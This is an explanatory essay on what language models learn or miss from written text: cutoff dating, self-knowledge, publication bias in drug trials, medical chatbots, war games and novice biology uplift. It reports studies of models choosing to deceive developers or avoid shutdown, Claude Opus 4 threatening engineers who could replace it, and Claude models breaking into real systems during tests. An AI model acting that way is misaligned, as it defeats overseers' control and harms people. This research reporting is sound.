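One view is that predicting text well enough requires modelling what produced it. Writers describe a single world, so their sentences constrain one another. A model could memorise separately that a train from Paris reaches Lyon before Marseille, that Marseille is warmer and that Lyon is inland, but something like a map would help it predict all of these sentences and many others. Ningyu Xu, Xipeng Qiu and colleagues (2025) support this view with evidence that human-like concepts can emerge from predicting language alone.

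The other position is that training produces a model of what people write. Training rewards a model for matching text, including its omissions and mistakes. If two possible worlds would lead people to write exactly the same things, a model cannot learn from any amount of text which one is real. *Language writ large* suggests that some of the apparent depth of ChatGPT's answers comes from constraints inherent in human language at scale, not from any connection between its words and the things they refer to.

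The positions overlap because what people write depends both on the world and on their habits of reporting it. A perfect predictor of their writing would need to model both. But the strong versions of the positions lead to different predictions about facts that people rarely report, as the table shows.

| Kind of fact | If prediction requires modelling the world | If the model only reflects what people write | Evidence |
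|---|---|---|---|
| Typical, but seldom mentioned (bananas are yellow) | Right, especially in larger models | Follows the mentions at any size | Early models followed the mentions, and much larger ones were mostly right |
| Unstated, but implied by many sentences (a phone moves with the table it is on) | Right | Wrong unless someone has written it | Right, though people have now written about this example |
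| Seldom mentioned, and implied by little else (where a housing block is) | Unknown | Unknown | Mostly unknown in Llama 2 |
| Familiar, but seldom stated in requests (the car must be at the car wash) | Applied when it matters | Applied when similar requests lead people to mention it | Some models apply it reliably, and others often do not |

The improvement on colours is a serious problem for the view that a model's picture of the world simply copies how often things are mentioned. A defender of the second position can reply that people do write "yellow" when someone asks what colour bananas are, so a good model of what people write would also answer correctly. This reply is reasonable, so direct questions with familiar answers cannot settle the dispute.

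Tests of consistency are more useful. Kauf and colleagues found that early models' judgements of which events are plausible carried over well from active to passive sentences, but less well to sentences with the same meaning in different words. A model that has learned about teachers and laptops should rate "the instructor purchased the computer" about as plausible as "the teacher bought the laptop". This favours the second position, at least for those models, although the probability of a sentence also depends on how common its words are. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* likewise recommends settling such arguments by looking for measurable differences between models that learn only from text and systems with other sources of information.

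The taxi and planet models predicted extremely well without learning a coherent street map or the law of gravity, so good prediction does not require a complete model of what produced the data. But large language models get many facts right that estimates based on word counts get wrong. A model seems to learn as much about the world as helps it predict its training data. It should therefore be more likely to learn an unwritten fact if a lot of other text would be hard to predict without it.

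### What an error or a correct answer can show

A language model that gets an unwritten fact wrong may still have an accurate picture of the world, because an accurate picture can be incomplete. Some errors come from having a good picture. For example, the blind adults who guessed that hippos have fur were probably reasoning from what they knew about other mammals. Someone with no organised knowledge of animals would have had no reason to choose fur.

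Answers that contradict each other are much stronger evidence against a world model than answers that are consistent but wrong. Five different laws of gravity are an example, and so are streets that only fit together if some pass over others. A researcher could look for such contradictions in a language model by taking every pair of villages in a district and asking which is further north. If the model puts A north of B, B north of C and C north of A, either it has no single map of the district or it didn't use one for those answers. If its answers are consistent but wrong, it may have a map with the villages in the wrong places.

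A correct answer does not show that a language model has a world model either. The model might have memorised the answer or relied on words that often occur together. It might also have a habit that happens to give the right answer, such as always recommending driving. Li and colleagues point out that a model with that habit would also recommend driving to the car wash to buy a gift card.

Researchers can get better evidence by changing the facts in a question so that the right answer changes. For example, they could give a model the heights of two roads out of a village and their distances from the river, and ask which would flood first. They could then raise the lower road, or move the river, and ask again. A model that changed its answer correctly across many such cases would be using some structure that matches how floods work. It could still be wrong about the roads out of a real village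 if nobody had written down where the water goes.

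## What does a model misjudge about itself and its situation?

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is, what it can do, what date it is, and whether someone is training, testing or using it. Pretraining text contains almost none of this, because people wrote that text before the model existed. Even the developers don't know how good a model will be at algebra until they have trained it. The text does include a lot about AI systems, but only older or fictional ones.

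A model is less able to infer facts about itself and its situation than facts like the fragility of glasses, because no sentence in the training text depends on how good the finished model will be at algebra. The model can only go by what people wrote about earlier systems, what it can learn from the conversation, and what its developers add in post-training or in the system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation.

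### Why the latest months look thin

The date is a partial exception, because the training text gives clues about the model's training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. A model could try to place its cutoff just after the latest events it has read about, but most of what people will eventually write about the last months before the cutoff has not been written by then. People keep writing about a month for years afterwards, in court reports, histories and passing mentions.

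Suppose that each month's events eventually produce 100 pages of text, and that developers stop collecting text at the end of June 2025.

| Month of the events | Pages written by the end of June 2025 (invented) |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | 100 |
| June 2024 | 80 |
| December 2024 | 50 |
| March 2025 | 30 |
| June 2025 | 10 |

Suppose also that the model takes its cutoff to be the last month with at least half the usual coverage. It will choose December 2024, six months too early. If a user asks for the date in June 2026 and the model answers as though no time has passed since its estimated cutoff, it will be 18 months behind. Six of those months come from thin coverage of the months before the real cutoff, and the other twelve come from the time since then, which the training text could not cover.

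A model could correct for both problems if it had learned that training data always contains relatively little text about the last months before the cutoff, and that people use models for a year or more after the cutoff. It could learn both facts from text about earlier models.

The invented numbers probably exaggerate the delay for news, most of which appears within days, and may understate it for history. Real evidence about the delay is indirect. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, counted phrases like "In 2015" in the training data of OLMo 2, which is public. The data ran to 2023, but the most frequent year was 2008 in the first stage of pretraining and 2010 in the second. This could happen because people write about a year long after it ends, or because the collection contains many old pages. *A Language Model from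 1913* (2026) also hints at a delay. It tested models trained only on historical text and found that descriptions of events became harder for them to predict close to the cutoff, sometimes shortly before it.

### Do models place the end of their data too early?

For *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles for every month from April 2016 to April 2023, and found which month's versions a model predicted best. RedPajama best predicted the versions from a month in mid-2019, although its training data included a copy of Wikipedia from 2023. The models in this study are now obsolete.

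Cheng and colleagues attributed the lag to old copies of articles in new collections of web pages, not to late writing. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's training data came from versions older than 2023. The test also showed no lag for *New York Times* articles, which don't exist in dozens of successive versions. Models' predictions of those articles got worse in early 2020, when the models' web data ended. Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) warns that a model with a recent official cutoff may repeat outdated facts as if they were current.

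Van Adrichem and colleagues used grammar instead. They gave 13 base models, which are pretrained but not post-trained, prompts such as "In 1987 there", varying the year. A model that continues with "was" treats the year as past, while "is" or "will" suggests that the year is present or future. They defined a model's implied current year as the first year for which the past tense was the less likely continuation. On average, it was 0.85 years from the true cutoff.

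In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked finished assistants 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events from 2021 to 2025. A program looked for dates after which the answers suddenly got worse. The last row of the table compares the latest of these dates with the cutoff each model gave when asked.

| Compared with the end of the data | Earlier | Same | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
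| Version of Wikipedia predicted best (13 base models) | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Year implied by verb tense (the same 13) | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Cutoff stated by the model (33 assistants) | 21 | 3 | 9 |

Models mostly err in the predicted direction on all three measures, but the delay before people write about events best explains the errors on the second measure. People write sentences like "In 2022 there were" mainly after 2022. If a model's data ends in 2023, that data includes only about a year of such sentences but several years of plans and forecasts for 2022, so the model may still treat 2022 as the present. Three Llama models with a December 2023 cutoff did treat 2022 as the present.

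The stated cutoffs probably have other causes as well. The official cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, was September 2021. OpenChat 3.5 and two newer OpenAI models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, gave the same date as their own, and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave it as one of two dates. GPT-OSS-120B's answers did not get worse until September 2023, and its official cutoff is July 2024. These models may have been repeating what people wrote about ChatGPT, or what ChatGPT said about itself. If so, they applied a true fact about an older system to themselves, which is a different error from underestimating the date because the training data contains little about recent months.

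Post-training can also make a model state a cutoff that is too late. Of the nine models that stated a date later than the detected one, four were Llama models that gave exactly the cutoff Meta published. They had probably learned it in post-training or from the prompt. Their answers about news got worse between three and nine months before that date, so the official date was accurate for the training data but overstated how recent the models' knowledge was.

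Some models' answers got worse in two steps. Claude Sonnet 4's average score, out of 2, fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and to 0.05 in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the steps correspond to separate stages of training. But models from Amazon, Google, Meta, Mistral and several other companies also had a first drop in early 2023, so a shared cause seems more likely, such as similar web data or harder questions from that point on.

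### The year a model states

The year implied by a model's grammar comes from pretraining, but the year it gives when asked comes largely from post-training. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked OLMo 2 for the current year in ten ways. Before post-training, its average answers were between 2011 and 2016, depending on the version, and varied with the wording. After post-training on example conversations, it answered 2023 every time.

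To find out why, they repeated the post-training with altered examples. When they removed every example containing a number of 1,000 or more, the model consistently answered 2021. When they instead added 200 to all the years, it answered 2223. So practice at following instructions made the answers consistent, but the model answered 2023 because of the years in the examples.

A system prompt giving a different year changed the year a model stated much more than it changed the model's verb tenses. One small version of OLMo 2, trained with such prompts, was tested on 351 years between 1900 and 2250. It stated the prompt's year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. Of the newer models tested, Qwen3.5-27B did best, stating the prompt's year 100% of the time and using matching tenses 53% of the time. Gemma3-27B, which is the same size, scored 30% and 26%.

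This test is much harder than anything a model faces in normal use, because a model told that it is 1900 has still read many sentences about 1950 in the past tense. When the small OLMo 2 model was told that the year was 2029, its tenses matched that date, but they didn't match when it was told 2017 or 2041. The results show that a model's answer to "What year is it?" is a poor test of whether it has adjusted to the date it was given, but they don't show that giving a model today's date is useless.

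### Vietnam's new provinces

A reform in Vietnam shows how this affects answers about the world. On July 1, 2025, the country merged its 63 provinces into 34. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models and found at least 20 that knew about the reform. When asked without a date which province an old address is in, 14 of those 20 gave only the new province at most 11% of the time. Adding a post-reform date to the question raised this to as much as 100%.

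The models had learned the new map but used the old one by default, a case of unused knowledge. One reason is that people had been writing addresses with the old provinces for years, but had only months to write about the new ones before these models' training data ended. Some people also keep using old names after a reform, so an answer with the old province doesn't always mean the model has mistaken the date. But if the answer gives only the old province, the user gets no warning that it may be out of date.

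For most models, the same date also worked better in the question than in the system prompt. In a small follow-up with 80 addresses, Phan and Nguyen put today's date in the system prompt and switched off step-by-step reasoning. Ten of 12 models still gave only the old province for at least 68% of the addresses. With reasoning on and an "as of" date in the question, seven of eight models never gave only the old province. The difference between these two results may not be due to position alone, because reasoning changed too.

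### What models claim to know

A model can also misjudge which facts it knows. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested this with 2,226 American facts tied to particular dates, such as a month's inflation rate or a company's share price. A model had to pick the right value from three or four options. In a separate request, it had to pick again, but each value now appeared twice, once for the model to say it knew the answer and once for it to say it was guessing.

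The table's first column leaves out facts that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's figure. A model that guessed would score about 27%. The claims in the second column cover all the facts, so the first two columns are not perfectly comparable.

| Model | Right | Claimed to know | Right when it claimed to know | Right when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
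| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

Qian and colleagues conclude that most of the leading models know more than they claim. This matters to them because they want to stop a model from passing off a remembered share price as a forecast. But it is not clearly a failure of self-knowledge, since somebody who can pick the right price from a list 61% of the time has good reason not to say "I know this value". GPT-5 was also right far more often when it claimed to know a value, so its claims were informative. The two small Qwen models misjudged themselves more seriously, because they claimed to know roughly 70% of the facts but scored little better than chance.

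Llama-3.3-70B also misjudged how recent its knowledge was. Its accuracy fell to about chance for figures after the second quarter of 2021, but its responses still claimed knowledge of figures up to early 2023, seven quarters later. GPT-5's above-chance accuracy and its claims of knowledge both ended in the third quarter of 2024, its official cutoff.

Pęzik and colleagues found that the same Llama model's answers about news events stayed accurate until 2023. A model's knowledge evidently doesn't end on a single date. Many newspapers report a celebrity's death, while few people write down the average exchange rate for a particular month, so a model's knowledge of exact figures may end long before its knowledge of big stories. The two studies also used different formats and thresholds, which could explain part of the difference in their results.

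### Predicting success and time

Judging whether one answer is right is easier than predicting how a whole task will go. A model has read many estimates of how long it takes to write a program or a report, nearly all of them by people about how long people take. Unless post-training corrects this, the model will probably tend to predict days for work it can finish in minutes. It will probably also underrate itself at tasks that older chatbots were known for getting wrong, though advertising for AI products might make it overconfident about other tasks. These predictions are based on what the training text contains, not on experiments.

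An experimenter could test whether a model underestimates itself because of descriptions of older systems in its training data or because of general caution learned in post-training. The experimenter would ask the model, before each of several hundred tasks, whether it will succeed and how long it will take, and then let it try. If the descriptions cause the errors, the model should underestimate itself most on tasks that those older systems were known to fail. General caution would make it underestimate itself more evenly across tasks.

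### Learning how an AI behaves by reading about AI

Text about AI may affect how a model acts as well as what it believes about itself. News stories tend to cover assistants that threaten people rather than ones that book the right train, and novels need robots that cause trouble. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) argues that the training text as a whole is more mixed. Most of its examples of real chatbots show them behaving well, but experts often write about how easily people can trick them, and discussions of future superintelligent AI concentrate on the danger that it will turn against people. A model that resembles the future systems more than the old chatbots might imitate the behavior described in the discussions of danger. The paper supports this argument with examples rather than a measurement of the text.

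In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, changing only what the training text said about AI. They then told each version that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding a shutdown. For some of the scenarios, they had generated thousands of training documents about AI systems facing similar choices, but they had generated none for the rest.

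| Text about AI | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| As found on the web | 45% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up only about 1% of the training text, but those about well-behaved AI had a very large effect, even on scenarios they did not cover. The evidence that negative stories do harm is weaker. With these stories added, the model chose the misaligned action 51% of the time, up from 45%. A model that couldn't tell the two actions apart would choose it 50% of the time, so the model could have become less consistent rather than more hostile. The rise also disappeared on scenarios the stories did not cover. Removing text about AI had a clearer effect, but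 the filter replaced about 9% of the pretraining documents, including both stories about evil robots and much ordinary discussion of AI, so we can't tell from the experiment which of these mattered.

Post-training reduced the differences but did not remove them. With a system prompt asking for good behaviour, the version trained on ordinary web text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, while the version with positive documents chose it 9% of the time. The version with extra negative documents ended up better behaved than the one trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away if a model's training data included plenty of it. These results come from small models choosing between two written options, so it is uncertain how much they apply to large models that act on their own.

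Anthropic, which develops Claude, has given a similar explanation for a real case. In tests before its release in 2025, Claude Opus 4 sometimes threatened engineers when told that they could replace it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a problem across the industry, with models from several companies taking such actions in fictional dilemmas. According to Euronews (2026), Anthropic believes the behaviour originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil. The filtering result makes that plausible but does not prove it, and the extra negative documents in the experiment did not leave the finished model worse.

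*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) points out that pretraining text never explicitly demonstrates the behaviour developers want from an assistant, and proposes adding first-person reflections on values to about a tenth of the documents.

### Errors that come from instructions and post-training

Some of a model's errors about itself and its situation come from gaps in the written record, such as the thin coverage of recent months and the lack of any text about the model itself. Other errors would remain even if the record were complete. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a model that denied knowing about any event from November 2023 onward, and shows that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past its official cutoff. Such a model has read about the events it denies knowing about, so the denial probably comes from post-training or from a stated cutoff.

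An instruction can have the same effect. When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as it would have on a past date, the rate at which it claimed to already know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy hardly changed (76% to 75%). GPT-5 was following the instruction, so this result is weak evidence of what it would claim if asked sincerely.

The most serious case involves four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. Their instructions had wrongly told them that they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic assessed the incidents in September 2026 and found that the models tended to dismiss or misread evidence that the systems were real. It could not trace this to a single cause in their training. A gap in the written record is an unlikely explanation, because the models had the evidence in front of them.

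## How far can advice be trusted where the deciding knowledge is unwritten?

Many people now act on what language models tell them. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical chatbots, cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. A model's advice can fail when it depends on something nobody wrote down, such as a company's unpublished trial results or a symptom the patient didn't think worth mentioning.

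### Drug trials that nobody published

Publication bias is the tendency to publish successful studies more readily than unsuccessful ones. It is hard to measure because researchers seldom have a list of the unpublished studies. They have one for antidepressants because companies that want to sell a drug in the United States must register their trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and report the results, good or bad. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files on 12 approved antidepressants with what appeared in medical journals.

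| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 5 | 3 | 16 |
| All | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

A trial could count as questionable if it missed its main target but did well on several lesser ones. In the journals, 48 of 51 trials (94%) appeared successful, compared with 38 of 74 (51%) in the FDA's files.

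Unpublished trials account for only about half of that difference. If the journals had described all 51 published trials as the FDA judged them, 37 would have been positive, or 73%. The rise from 73% to 94% comes from 11 articles that presented an unsuccessful trial as a success. Each highlighted a favourable result that was not the main outcome the researchers had chosen in advance, and nine left out the result for that main outcome.

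The drugs had benefits, but the bias exaggerated them. Turner and colleagues measured each drug's effect as the difference between the average results on the drug and on a placebo, divided by the spread of patients' scores. The average effect was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher. The researchers could not tell whether companies had held back the missing trials or journals had rejected them. The unpublished trials were about as large as the published ones, so size doesn't explain why they went unpublished.

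Reporting has improved since then. In a follow-up, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and seven of the 15 negative ones (47%, up from 11% for the older drugs). They still exaggerated the average effect by about a fifth, and reporting differed widely between drugs. The FDA had two positive and five negative trials of vilazodone, but journals had published only the positive ones.

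A model could summarise the published trials of vilazodone perfectly and still give the user a false impression. A model answering from memory can draw on more information, because the FDA's reviews are public and Turner's work is well known. If asked whether companies publish antidepressant trials selectively, it would very probably say yes. But it might still not lower its estimate when asked how well vilazodone works, which would be another case of unused knowledge.

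For most treatments and most fields of research, nobody keeps a complete list of studies, so a model can't identify which results are missing, even when it's clear that some are. Reducing every estimate by a standard amount would help on average, but the reduction would be too large for some estimates and too small for others, since the exaggeration for the 12 older drugs ranged from 11% to 69%.

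A researcher could test whether models inherit this optimism by asking one to estimate the effects of all 16 antidepressants and comparing its errors with the number of trials missing from the journals for each drug. The published record is the likely cause if the model overestimates most for the drugs with the most missing trials. A similar overestimate for every drug may instead come from a general tendency to give encouraging answers. The test would also need to include less famous drugs, because a model could have memorised Turner's figures.

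### What patients do not say

Some of the information that decides a medical case isn't written anywhere until the patient supplies it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much of it goes missing at that point. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK written descriptions of patients with problems ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants had to imagine being the patient, choose what kind of care they needed and name the conditions that might be responsible.

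Three groups consulted a language model, and a fourth used its usual sources, mostly search engines or trusted health websites. The researchers also gave the full descriptions directly to the models, all of which are now obsolete. The table shows how often each stage produced at least one relevant condition.

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads the full description | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
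| Model talks with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant gives a final answer | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |

On average, accuracy fell by about 26 percentage points when the model had to rely on what a participant typed. It fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's answer. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for people without a model as for people with one.

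Incomplete accounts can explain only the first of these losses. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the first message left out information the model needed. Participants mentioned further symptoms later in seven of those 16, so at least nine of the 30 accounts stayed incomplete. That share would be enough to explain the whole 26-point loss, but 30 conversations is a small sample, and the models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

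The larger loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 39% were right, so they did little better than someone picking at random from the model's suggestions. Part of the drop came from listing fewer conditions, but many participants also left out a right answer that was on their screen.

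Better accounts from patients would also do little to help people decide what care to seek. Even with the full description, the models chose the right kind of care only 56% of the time, and people in all four groups did so about 43% of the time. *CARE-Bench* cites a 2026 study of written cases in which ChatGPT Health, a more recent product, underestimated the urgency of 52% of clear emergencies and overestimated the urgency of 65% of cases that people could manage at home.

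The participants were not ill, and they had the description in front of them while they typed. They left out details that they thought were not worth typing or did not realise mattered. A person in real pain might give a fuller account, or might be too frightened to give one. Real patients also have to notice their symptoms before they can report them.

Simulated patients don't reproduce the problem. When Bean and colleagues replaced the human participants with language models, these simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time. They also found different scenarios hard than people did. One possible reason is that a model playing a patient passes on more of the description than a person would. A developer who tested a medical chatbot only on simulated patients would think it much safer than it is.

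Doctors deal with incomplete accounts by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites an older study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis a doctor made from the referral letter and an interview matched the final diagnosis for 66 of them. The letter and the patient's answers were therefore usually enough. A model can ask questions too, but it also has to use the answers. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) reports that models sorting patients by urgency rely too heavily on the main complaint and make poor use of what they learn afterwards.

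### Crises that ended quietly

Historians write much more about crises that led to war or nearly did than about border incidents that two officers settled by telephone. If 95 out of 100 incidents end quietly and produce two pages each, while the other five lead to fighting and produce 1,000 pages each, then 96% of the pages describe incidents that escalated. A model that treated those pages as a fair sample would predict that almost any incident will get worse, much as the early models predicted that people would be murdered.

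*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) offered this kind of explanation for why models that are now obsolete tended to escalate conflicts when they played national leaders in a war game. It suggested that the models had learned to do so from research on international relations, which pays more attention to how conflicts escalate than to how they calm down.

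The suggestion is plausible, but models could escalate in a war game for other reasons. A model may treat the game as a story that is supposed to have drama. Launching a missile in the game kills nobody, and the prompt may include instructions to pursue a country's interests but little about the harm war causes. Post-training could also affect how readily a model threatens or compromises.

The design of a newer experiment shows how hard these causes are to separate. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. One country was always the aggressor, and each game started either level or with a slight disadvantage. Some games could run for 40 turns unless one side won outright, while others had a deadline after 12 to 20 turns. A player that is losing as a deadline approaches has a reason to take risks, regardless of what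 was in its training data.

Comparing the open-ended games with the games that had deadlines can't isolate the effect of time pressure, because their plots also differed. The open-ended games were about alliances and shifts in power, while the games with deadlines were about resources, first strikes, standoffs and the survival of a regime. Comparisons between the models have a similar problem, because Gemini played ten of its 14 games against a deadline and Claude played six of its 14.

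Researchers could check the training-text explanation by asking the same models, outside any game, what share of past crises between nuclear powers ended without fighting. If a model gives a reasonable figure but still escalates in the game, a mistaken belief about how often such crises end without fighting is not the main cause. They could also have people who have read the same histories play the game. The most direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, adding accounts of quietly settled crises to the training text of only one. Tice and colleagues used that method to study how stories about AI affect a model's behaviour.

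Even a careful experimenter would struggle to find correct answers to compare the models' answers with, because governments keep many settled incidents secret and some may be recorded only in the memories of the people who were on the telephone. Until somebody runs such tests, an adviser could reasonably use a model to list a government's options, but should not rely on its estimate of how such crises usually end.

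### Novices in a laboratory

In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera argues that reading cannot replace learning laboratory skills from a mentor, and that people who estimate the danger of AI helping somebody make a biological weapon have neglected this. If Olvera is right, a model that knows everything in the textbooks might still be of little use to a beginner.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with the models' safety filters off. The others had only the internet. Nobody gave either group instructions or advice, and the staff who assessed the results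 did not know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The largest difference on a single task was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with models and 55% without, just short of statistical significance. But people with models got further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

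The trial had so few successes that it could easily have missed a real benefit. If the models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the improvement. Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. The results are therefore compatible with no benefit, or with more than twice the chance of success.

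Models helped far more with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to models raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The results of the two studies may differ because the laboratory work required skill that cannot be learned from text. Both groups in the laboratory trial also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which would make sense if they needed to see somebody do the work.

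But the individual tasks don't fit that explanation well. Far more beginners managed to grow cells than the researchers had predicted. The researchers had expected this task to be hard because it depends on clean technique and a trained eye. Many more beginners failed at assembling DNA, which begins with planning that a person can do entirely on a computer.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations and found that many who failed at that task had an unworkable plan, and that the models had often given incorrect advice about the plan. The original count had suggested that most failed at the bench, because 56 people with models had asked for the right materials and only 12 had succeeded. But many of the 56 had asked for several materials and then used the wrong ones. On their last attempt, only 29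 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded.

The people who planned correctly may also have been more capable in general, so 41% could be too high an estimate for everyone else. Even so, the notebooks show that about half of those who began the task failed because of errors unrelated to manual skill. More than half of the people with a workable plan still failed, so there may also be a practical barrier.

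### Two readings of the risk

The trial can be read as reassuring, because expert biology advice on a screen did not make beginners competent in the laboratory. Nearly everyone failed, even though the organisers provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which someone acting alone would have to obtain. One of the researchers wrote in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that the result had surprised most of the experts consulted and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

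The worrying interpretation is that the trial's results reflect the mistakes of mid-2025 models and the inexperience of their users. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and cope better with badly written questions. Participants also made limited use of the models, since 40% of those with access never showed one a picture of their work. Similarly, according to the METR post, a trial like this may underestimate what people could do with more practice or better tools.

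The reanalysis makes the second reading considerably stronger. Part of the barrier that looked like unwritten skill was wrong advice about written knowledge, which developers can correct with better models. The trial can't show how much of a barrier would then remain, because so few participants reached the later stages with a good plan. It is evidence that mid-2025 models gave most beginners little help, but its results are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

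### Can a written test measure unwritten know-how?

Developers also try to test for practical knowledge directly. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes an unpublished multiple-choice test that OpenAI built with Gryphon Scientific. Some answers were meant to be known only to people who had tried the procedure, and others only to people who worked in the field or tracked down a paper's authors. Every model tested scored above 63%, the score of an expert who outperforms four in five of the others. None reached 80%, the score the experts would get if their most popular answer to each question were used.

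*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) tested whether models could find the mistake in a laboratory method. Scientists with doctorates wrote down methods that they had used themselves and that were not available online, so a model could not pass just by having read them before.

A model that does well on such tests has either found traces of the knowledge in other text or worked it out from general principles. Either way, the knowledge is less hidden than the question writers believed. But the tests can cover only knowledge that an expert could put into a question. They also describe the situation for the model, whereas a beginner at the bench has to notice that something is wrong before asking a model about it. The multiple-choice test also includes the right answer among its options.

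Newer tests leave more of that work to the model. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks based on raw data from routine experiments. OpenAI says it used raw data because earlier tests relied on pictures chosen for scientific papers, which may hide the failures and ambiguous results of everyday work. Selecting individual pictures this way is also a form of publication bias.

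In *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), models design their own experiments in simulations built mostly on data from real laboratories. The best model averaged less than 50 out of 100. Claude Opus 5.5's most common experimental error was to accept an explanation without running a test that could distinguish it from the alternatives. Scientific papers may encourage that habit, since researchers mostly write up the explanation that survived and write little about the ones they ruled out. The habit could equally come from training that rewards a model for reaching an answer quickly.

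### Human advisers with the same gaps

Models are trained on the same journals that doctors read, and Turner and colleagues were worried about doctors' decisions. Experts can also be too optimistic about research. Before the laboratory trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of people with models and 12% of those using the internet without models would complete the core tasks. The real figures were about 5% and 7%. The forecast for the internet group was also too high, so they had misjudged the difficulty of the work as well as the usefulness of the models.

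A human adviser has an advantage when they can observe the missing fact themselves. A doctor can see that a patient is struggling to breathe, and a laboratory supervisor can see that a student is holding the instrument at the wrong angle, without being told. People who have spent years in a job also know about failures that were never published, although each has seen only a few places and may remember the dramatic cases best.

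Collins and Thorne also say that people assess their own expertise before they make a claim and that models do not. The claim about models is too strong for recent ones, because GPT-5 was right much more often about the figures it claimed to know than about the others. People are not reliable at this either, but a patient can ask a surgeon how many times he or she has done an operation, and the answer refers to real operations.

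Models have the advantage when the missing fact is written down somewhere people seldom look. Few doctors have time to read the FDA's file on every drug they prescribe, but a model with access to the file could check it in minutes. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) points out that some medical information remains out of models' reach because publishers charge for it. A doctor may be able to read it through a hospital's journal subscriptions.

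Having a doctor use the model on a patient's behalf does not automatically combine the strengths of both. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors who used a language model diagnosed written cases only slightly better than doctors who did not, and both groups did worse than the model alone. Those cases were already written out, so the doctors could not use their skill at examining and questioning patients.

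### Why these errors go unnoticed

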